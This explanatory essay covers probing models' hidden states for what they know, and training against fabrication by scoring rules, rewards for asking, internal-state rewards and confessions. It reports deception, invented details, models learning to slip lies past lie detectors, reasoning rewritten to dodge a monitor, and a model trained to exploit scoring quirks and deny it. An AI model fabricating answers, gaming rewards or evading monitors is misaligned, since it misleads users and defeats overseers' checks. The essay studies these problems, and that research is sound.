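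Burns and colleagues noted that the method works only if a model actively evaluates whether its input is true, and they didn't test it on models that lie. The method also works poorly when details are missing. If two people are equally likely to have paid for a meal, the right credence for each is 0.5, but the loss pushes the probe away from it.

### Whatever stands out most

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency rule doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p₁ = h and p₂ = 1 − h has no loss at all:

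[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

An animal detector therefore meets the requirement as well as a perfect truth detector would. The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that the fitting procedure will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In one experiment, probes trained without labels were used to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the hidden states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them detected the added word perfectly instead. In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. A probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the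 hidden states still contained the right answer, though it wasn't their most prominent feature.

Random words are easy to remove from a dataset, but other people's opinions are harder to deal with. Farquhar and colleagues doubt Burns's suggestion that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the right one. They argue that representing the beliefs of many different groups and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. The human simulator's answers would also pass the consistency test if the imagined human were consistent.

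Better preparation of the data helps only partly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, but that the next most prominent difference need not reflect what the model knows.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Another response is to build models for which researchers know both the right answer and when the output will differ from it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 96 altered models by training eight models on each of twelve datasets. Each altered model answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, as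 in 25 + 31 = 66.

The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts. There the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either. On Bob's prompts the two differ, and probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues measured success as

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

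The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered 75%, an AUROC of just under 0.8. Burns and colleagues' method recovered 54% under the same conditions, and only 15% when fitted to all the prompts together, as its inventors intended.

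The models apparently represented the right answer even when they didn't need it to produce Bob's. In addition, a model needs the correct sum to work out Bob's answer, so it isn't surprising that the sum is still in the hidden states. But in another dataset, the task was to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, and Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never". The best probing method recovered 86% of the gap there, compared with 81% for addition.

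Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without any examples of them. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on a new question departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. For the expense form, researchers could record the pattern for dates that the assistant copied correctly and flag entries that departed from it, although this might also flag an unusual receipt.

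These results are encouraging about the difference between what a model represents and what it outputs, but less informative about the human simulator. People could check the answers to the questions, so a probe that tracked what a well-informed person would conclude could have scored just as well.

### Turning hidden states into text

More recent tools can answer more than yes-or-no questions. In December 2025 Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations, the numbers that make up their hidden states. They are close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. A model may be able to do some of this without a separate tool, since Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists evidence from October 2025 that language models can introspect on their internal states. In both cases, researchers would still have to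 check whether an answer came from the hidden states or from a good guess about what such a model would represent.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. Training needs no human labels. It rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the hidden state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". This is the same pattern as with the undated receipt, although the word "believed" assumes the point in dispute.

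Suppose the method described the hidden state just before the date field as "receipt has no purchase date, about to guess one in March". This alone wouldn't establish that the assistant had registered the missing date, because nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being faithful. The copy that writes them is a capable language model, so it might infer from traces of the receipt in the hidden state that the date is missing, even if the assistant never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. For the receipt, one could change the description to "receipt is dated 9 March", reconstruct a hidden state from the altered text, put it into the assistant, and see whether the entry changed.

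Such checks matter because a plausible explanation is easy to get. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, so it found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A description of an untrained copy of the assistant would be a useful control.

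Some tools stay closer to the model's own computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a "lens" that uses a single linear step per layer to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, the improved lens more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons as detectors, which requires no labelled examples. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Where researchers have labels, as with the receipts whose dates they deleted, an ordinary probe is probably the better choice.

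Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the information instead of removing it. This suggests a way to get some of the missing labels for the tax numbers. Researchers could train the assistant to stop giving numbers that it reliably gives now, confirm that those numbers are still recoverable, and test whether a reporter detects them. A hidden number may not resemble one that the model simply fails to recall, but researchers could at least check the reporter's answer about it.

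Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of the Anthropic team's aims is to inspect a model's internal activity to catch misbehaviour that the model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. The team still sees a need to improve and evaluate this monitoring, as well as to use it.

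Lindsey sees this work as urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This matters for fabrication because the clearest evidence that a model had noticed a missing detail, in the case of the invented phone number, came from its written reasoning. If models stop writing such conclusions down, researchers will have to look for them in the hidden states.

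### What a solution would settle

Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks, and their argument relies only on a weak sense of the word. The predictor gets the footage right, so something inside it must reflect the tampering. EleutherAI, a research group, describes the problem on its page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as a lack of reliable ways to understand models' "beliefs". Calling a model's internal states beliefs assumes more, because a state can help the model predict something without being coherent enough, or used widely enough, to count as a belief.

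Even the modest argument doesn't apply to the expense form. The predictor had to register the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but the assistant could have written "14 March" without registering anything about the receipt. We need other evidence that the assistant registered the gap, such as a probe that passes its controls.

A direct translator also needs something to translate. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The assistant probably has some internal counterpart to "the receipt shows no date", but it may have none to "I believe the purchase was on 14 March". If it has none, training a reporter to answer questions about the assistant's beliefs would train it to make up answers. Farquhar and colleagues add that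 nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or what they think the model knows.

Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the outside world to avoid depending on what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". A perfect reporter of this kind, asked about the receipt, would answer that it shows no purchase date. The accountant could then reject the entry, and could also rule out one honest error, that the assistant mistook the closing date of the special offer for the purchase date.

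It would still be unclear whether the answer was a lie. Lena might have invented the date to mislead the accountant, typed it from habit after forgetting that the receipt had none, or entered any date so she could go home. In all three cases, she could truthfully answer "no" if asked afterwards whether the receipt shows a date. The accountant would learn more from a reporter that explained how the date came to be entered, but to train one, researchers would need examples in which they already knew whether a model had concealed a gap, overlooked it or ignored it.

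## Whether honesty training should act on internal states

Developers can train the assistant to stop inventing dates without knowing why it wrote "14 March", but they have to decide what the training should reward. They could score only what the assistant writes, or they could also read its hidden states and reward answers that match what those states indicate about whether the question is answerable.

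### True statements or honest speakers

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging AI systems by whether their statements are true. It proposes that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a system could feasibly have recognised as such. This standard doesn't require deciding what a model believes. If the receipt plainly shows no date, giving a date with a 3% chance of being right is negligent whether the assistant lied, overlooked the gap or didn't care.

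The alternative is honesty relative to belief, which requires a speaker to assert only what it believes. A statement can meet one standard and fail the other. If the assistant mistakes the closing date of a special offer for the purchase date, its entry is false but honest. If it invents "14 March" and happens to be right, the entry is true, but the assistant had no reason to believe it.

Requiring a model's statements to be true only works if someone can tell which ones are false. When nobody can, training rewards whatever the judges believe, so a model that predicts what humans would believe could pass for one that honestly reports its own beliefs. Requiring statements to match the model's beliefs would in principle cover those cases too, but researchers would have to measure those beliefs. A badly informed model could also meet this standard while being wrong about almost everything.

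Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, mostly uses the standard based on belief. Anthropic wants a model that "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" and that conveys neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also avoid stating falsehoods, which is closer to a standard for statements. The constitution also says that Claude shouldn't act in a way that contradicts a reasoning process it has completed. A Claude model that decided in its written reasoning to ask for a phone number and then made one up would break that rule, whatever its hidden states contained.

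The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells the assistant to refuse rather than lie when someone asks about confidential instructions, and permits an untruth only as a last resort (OpenAI, 2025). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules of an earlier version, which dealt separately with lying, factual errors and uncertainty. "Do not lie" and the rule against factual errors ranked above "Express uncertainty" and the advice to state assumptions, which were only guidelines. A wrong date would break one of the higher-ranked rules whether it was a lie or an error, but a date that happened to be right would break one only if it counted as a lie.

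### A score that makes guessing a bad bet

Training on outputs can encourage or discourage fabrication, depending on the scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten widely used tests of language models gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it doesn't know.

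Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's credence in its best answer is c, it can expect

score for answering = c − k(1 − c)

When errors cost nothing, k is 0 and the expected score is simply c. Any guess with some chance of being right then beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and setting the penalty at k = t/(1 − t). Answering then pays only if

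c > (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives c − ct > t − ct, which simplifies to c > t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering when its credence is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but that would put the threshold at two thirds.) An invented date with a credence of 3% then has an expected score of 0.03 − 3 × 0.97 = −2.88, so the assistant should leave the field blank. Writing "EUR" with a credence of 95% has an expected score of 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80, so it should answer. The table also includes the traveller's name, for which two colleagues are equally likely, and three other thresholds.

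| Entry | Credence | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3% | 0.03 | −0.94 | −2.88 | −8.70 |
| Traveller | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| Currency | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model can score well under the rule only if its answers depend on how likely they are to be right. Training with this score would thus reward a model for using whatever internal sign of uncertainty it has. Researchers wouldn't have to measure credences, find that sign, or decide whether it is a belief.

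Some national exams use similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want each question to include its threshold, because if the penalty is unstated, a cautious model could be best under one possible penalty and a bold model under another. A stated threshold also makes a model easy to audit, because researchers can vary it and check whether the model abstains more as it rises.

On a form, the rule has no score for an entry like "14 March (assumed)", which is neither a plain answer nor an abstention. If a receipt is undated, leaving the date blank is correct, so a blank arguably deserves a point instead of zero. Better test scoring also won't help much if the rest of training encourages unsupported claims, as RLHF for user satisfaction did with claims about products.

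### Training a model to stop and ask

In two projects from 2026, researchers trained models on tasks from which they had removed information, so they knew what was missing. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems, deleted a sentence that contained a number, and checked that each problem could no longer be solved. They mixed these with an equal number of complete problems.

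The model could attempt a solution or reply that the information was insufficient. If it correctly reported a gap, the software supplied the deleted sentence so the model could solve the problem. The reward gave a weight of 0.3 to detecting the gap and 0.7 to the right final answer. The detection reward halved with each turn the model took before asking. Asking about a complete problem brought a penalty, so a model couldn't do well by asking every time.

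The table shows how often four small models identified incomplete problems. The "prompt" column shows results for the untrained models when told that information might be missing. The "imitation" column shows results after training the models to copy good responses to the same kind of problem.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt | Imitation | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% | 45.7% | 64.6% | 90.8% |
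| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.5% |

For three of the models, a prompt produced most of the improvement in detection, and training added only 5 to 8 percentage points. This fits the 2023 finding that a hint greatly reduces fabrication. These models could apparently already recognise most of the gaps, and training mainly taught them to report a gap without a reminder. Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, seems to have needed practice in recognising gaps as well.

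Training helped more with the whole task. Qwen2.5-3B eventually solved 54.9% of problems with the prompt and 73.5% with reward training, after asking if necessary. When the trained model reported a gap in a mixed set of problems, it was right 98% of the time, so it hadn't become indiscriminately cautious. The trained models also did better on general-knowledge questions from which Qiu and colleagues had removed a premise. But a real user may not have the missing detail, and deleting one sentence from a mathematics problem produces only one kind of gap.

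Lu and colleagues developed a training method for tool calls, StateAlign, after finding that Qwen3-8B would note a missing value and then invent one. The method uses about 30,000 situations, just over half of them paired with a version that differs in one condition. For example, the model should issue a command if the user has given the required phone number, but ask for the number if it is missing. Issuing the command too early ends the exercise with no reward. Other situations require the model to look a value up, decline an impossible request or stop because the job is done.

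StateAlign also scores the text along the way, including the model's written reasoning. A frozen copy of the original model calculates how probable each token would be in each version of the situation, given a description of the right course of action:

token score = log P(token, if the value is missing) − log P(token, if the value is supplied)

The researchers limit this score, which applies when the value really is missing, to between −1 and 1. "I need to ask for the number" gets a positive score because it fits that situation better, while a remark that the number is probably already known gets a negative one. The method therefore uses a model's internal probabilities as well as its final output, but it doesn't need a probe.

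Qwen3-8B mentioned the missing value in 94.9% of its responses before training and 95.2% after, so it didn't get better at detecting missing values. Among those responses, it correctly asked in 68.8% before training and 83.2% after. When its reasoning had concluded that it should ask or do something else first, it issued the command anyway in 17.4% of cases before training and 4.5% after. When nothing was missing, it chose the right command about as well as before.

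Much of this gain may not depend on StateAlign's design. LoopTool, an earlier training method, reached 80.6% on asking. The token scores made a clearer difference in a test where the model had no tool for the job. Training on task outcomes alone raised the 14-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate from 53.9% to 56.9%, and adding the token scores lowered it to 45.0%. That is still high, and the experiments covered only models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

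### Three uses for the internal signal

Neither project used a probe. A developer with a good probe for the unanswerable signal could use it to monitor the model, to strengthen that signal while the model answers, or to provide a reward in training.

A monitor warns someone without changing the model. On the expense form, it could highlight the date field and prompt the employee to check it. Such a warning would be useful because the answers themselves rarely contain one. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. When the models answered questions that lacked necessary context, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or noted what was missing.

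Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built a monitor for factual claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. One probe finds the claims in the text and another estimates whether each is false. They trained the second probe on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model that checked the claims by searching the web. Of the claims the monitor flagged, 85% to 88% were false, but it caught only 56% to 61% of the false claims. When Gemma, without further training, received these warnings as it wrote and could correct itself, its hallucinations fell by roughly 30%.

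That is good enough to be useful, though an employee can't assume that a date without a warning is genuine. The figures also come from answers about biology, law and history. If invented dates are rarer on expense forms, a larger share of the warnings will be false alarms.

The second use, often called steering, changes hidden states while the model is answering. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a 2023 method that made a model's answers more truthful by shifting the activity of some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The evidence described earlier is less encouraging. The strongest steering Lavi and colleagues tried made models decline answerable questions too, and steering mostly failed in medical triage. Steering might work better if a monitor switched it on only when it detected a gap, but then a written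 reminder might work just as well.

The probe's third use is to grade the model during training. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma review each flagged claim and decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes estimated whether the retraction or correction dealt with the problem, and their estimates became part of the reward. Gemma itself judged whether the text was clear and on topic, since the probes were not designed to assess this.

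With training, monitoring and a choice among 32 candidate corrections, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
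- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

So most of the improvement depended on keeping the monitor running, and the model's own behavior changed only modestly. The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so that change did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard tests barely changed. Grading with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

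The probes were also better than Gemma's written grades at identifying good corrections. When Prasad and colleagues selected from 256 corrections, the ones chosen using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. But the probes had been trained on Gemini's verdicts and Gemma had not, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that Gemma had knowledge it couldn't express. Gemini also graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes it made would have affected both the training and the evaluation.

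### Satisfying the detector without becoming honest

A probe learns from examples of how a model behaves before honesty training. Once the probe's reading affects the reward, training favours anything that improves that reading. The model may become more honest, or it may change the internal states the probe reads and go on behaving as before.

This creates a problem for the belief-based standard in cases of fabrication. Suppose developers penalise the assistant whenever it writes a date while its hidden states register that the date is missing. The assistant could learn to leave the field blank, but training could also weaken that signal until the assistant invents a date without registering that the real one is missing. The standard would then count the invented date as an honest error instead of a lie, although the accountant would still receive a false date.

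Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how serious the general problem is. They built about 65,000 examples, each containing some facts and a question for a model, along with one truthful response and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant about rumours of an incident, and the assistant can either disclose the incident recorded in its log or deny it.

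The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples to detect lies, and used it when labelling the rest. They assumed that ordinary raters preferred the lies unless the detector alerted them. A truthful response was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting preferences using two methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores, so it can explore. In DPO, it learns only from the fixed pairs of responses.

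| Training method | Lies the detector caught before training | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

A calculation shows what must have happened in the middle row. If a model lied every time and the detector caught a share d of its lies, it could expect

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

points per answer. That is more than the 1 point for honesty only if d is below one third. At 57%, indiscriminate lying would have earned about 0.29 points, so honesty should have won easily. The model lied anyway because exploration had led it to lies that the detector missed.

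The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, the training method, and the penalty for drifting from an honest reference model, which a developer can partly control. With GRPO, models became mostly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, and generally became honest when it caught more than 90%. DPO kept the rate of lying below 25% for realistic detectors. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left around 90% of answers as undetected lies.

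The models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers found no clear trend with size. They expect detectors to improve as models grow, but also expect larger models to learn faster from the few lies a detector misses. Developers of the strongest reasoning models tend to use weaker penalties for drift, which would remove one of the protections.

The experiment also rewarded lying by design, giving an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth. That is a stronger incentive to lie than most training creates, but a company that rewards its assistant for completing forms creates a weaker version of it. As long as an invented date is rewarded more than a blank, the detector has to counteract that reward in every case it is meant to prevent.

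### Keeping some probes out of the training

Supporters of internal rewards can reply that a developer can use separate probes, which play no part in training, to check whether the model has really changed. Prasad and colleagues never trained Gemma for or against the probes in their monitor, and those probes still worked on the trained model. The corrections selected using the reward probes were also equally good whether the probes were run on the trained model's hidden states or the original model's.

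Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the trained model's output, so the trained model can't raise its reward just by changing its own hidden states. This precaution can't be enough by itself, because Cundy and Gleave also used the original model's hidden states, and some of their models still learned to get lies past the detector. More likely, the result was better because Gemma had no separate incentive to leave its errors in place. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe, and accept that more training might reverse this.

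Many of the lies that the defeated detector missed in Cundy and Gleave's experiment still scored higher than truthful answers, but not high enough to trigger it. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, but would also have raised more false alarms. Developers could notice such a shift in scores by comparing their distribution before and after training.

A held-out probe becomes less independent if developers keep adjusting the training until the probe no longer flags a problem. For missing details, a check less prone to this weakness is to delete the dates from new receipts, give the receipts to the assistant, and count how many dates it invents. If the signal disappears but the assistant still invents dates, the training has impaired the detector without fixing the problem.

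Written reasoning needs the same protection as hidden states. Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment that penalised a model when a monitor found a plan to exploit the scoring in its reasoning. The model's reasoning then changed to avoid triggering the monitor. OpenAI's estimates of deception in ChatGPT also rely on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. If a company trained its models to avoid triggering that monitor, a fall in the measured rate of deception would be much harder to interpret.

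### Rewarding an admission afterwards

Another approach keeps the reward for the answer unchanged and asks the model for a separate account of what it did. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions". After its main answer, the model writes a confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. An assistant that invented a date would lose no reward by admitting it. According to Dietz and colleagues, the trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

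The separation matters because, under a single reward, training teaches the assistant to keep quiet if admitting that "14 March" is a guess lowers the score for the form. With separate rewards, the assistant does best by completing the task as well as it can and then reporting anything it invented. It still has a reason to invent, so the false date may remain on the form. The confession helps only if the employee or the accountant sees it, or if software holds the form back until someone does.

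Dietz and colleagues separate the two roles further. They train a small set of additional weights, the "honest persona", which is switched on only after the model has answered. It reviews the answer but can't affect it. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a scoring system and to deny doing so. Without the extra weights, the model never admitted to exploiting them. With the weights, it identified 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others.

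An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, with no information about the quirks, flagged 46.1% of the same exploitative answers from their text alone. The difference suggests that the persona used something the altered model had learned. The persona performed just as well when the researchers left all topics related to exploiting rewards out of its training. It is less clear that the persona reads the internal states that produced the answer. The most accurate versions, at 96% overall, kept the extra weights active while the model reprocessed the conversation, which alters those states. Versions that preserved the original states were 85% to 87% accurate overall.

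A confession raises the same doubt as a follow-up question, because the assistant may have noticed the gap only when it looked at the receipt again. This matters to someone who wants to know whether the assistant lied, though not to the accountant. Dietz and colleagues wanted to train only on misbehaviour that the model was aware of, but they acknowledge that they couldn't know what it had been "thinking".

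### How the choice depends on the verdict

If the assistant lied, its fault was writing something that didn't match what it registered internally, and internal states are the natural place to look for that mismatch. This verdict favours the standard based on belief, together with monitoring and separately rewarded confessions. It also makes a reward based on internal states more appealing, but that reward is riskiest in this case, because a model already disposed to say what it doesn't believe could keep doing so while the detector's reading improves. A developer who used the reward anyway would need an accurate detector, limited training pressure and probes kept out of training.

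An honest error calls for a different response, because the assistant has no concealed belief to report. A confession would reveal little unless it made the assistant check its work. The standard for statements still applies, since a wrong entry on the form is equally harmful whether or not the assistant is sincere. If the signal is present but unused, developers can train the assistant on tasks with missing details, or have a monitor turn the signal into a written reminder. If the signal is nearly absent, as with "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, a reward based on internal states has little signal to use.

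If the assistant invents answers out of indifference to the truth, that suggests changing the reward. An assistant that fills in dates because complete forms score well should stop when an invented date scores lower than a blank, as the rule from Kalai and colleagues is designed to ensure. The score can depend on outputs alone, provided that someone can check them. Probes would be useful mainly for fields like the restaurant's tax number, where a grader can't tell what the assistant had learned. Training the assistant to confess might also work, since an indifferent assistant would write whatever earned the reward, but its confessions would be accurate only as long as someone kept checking them.
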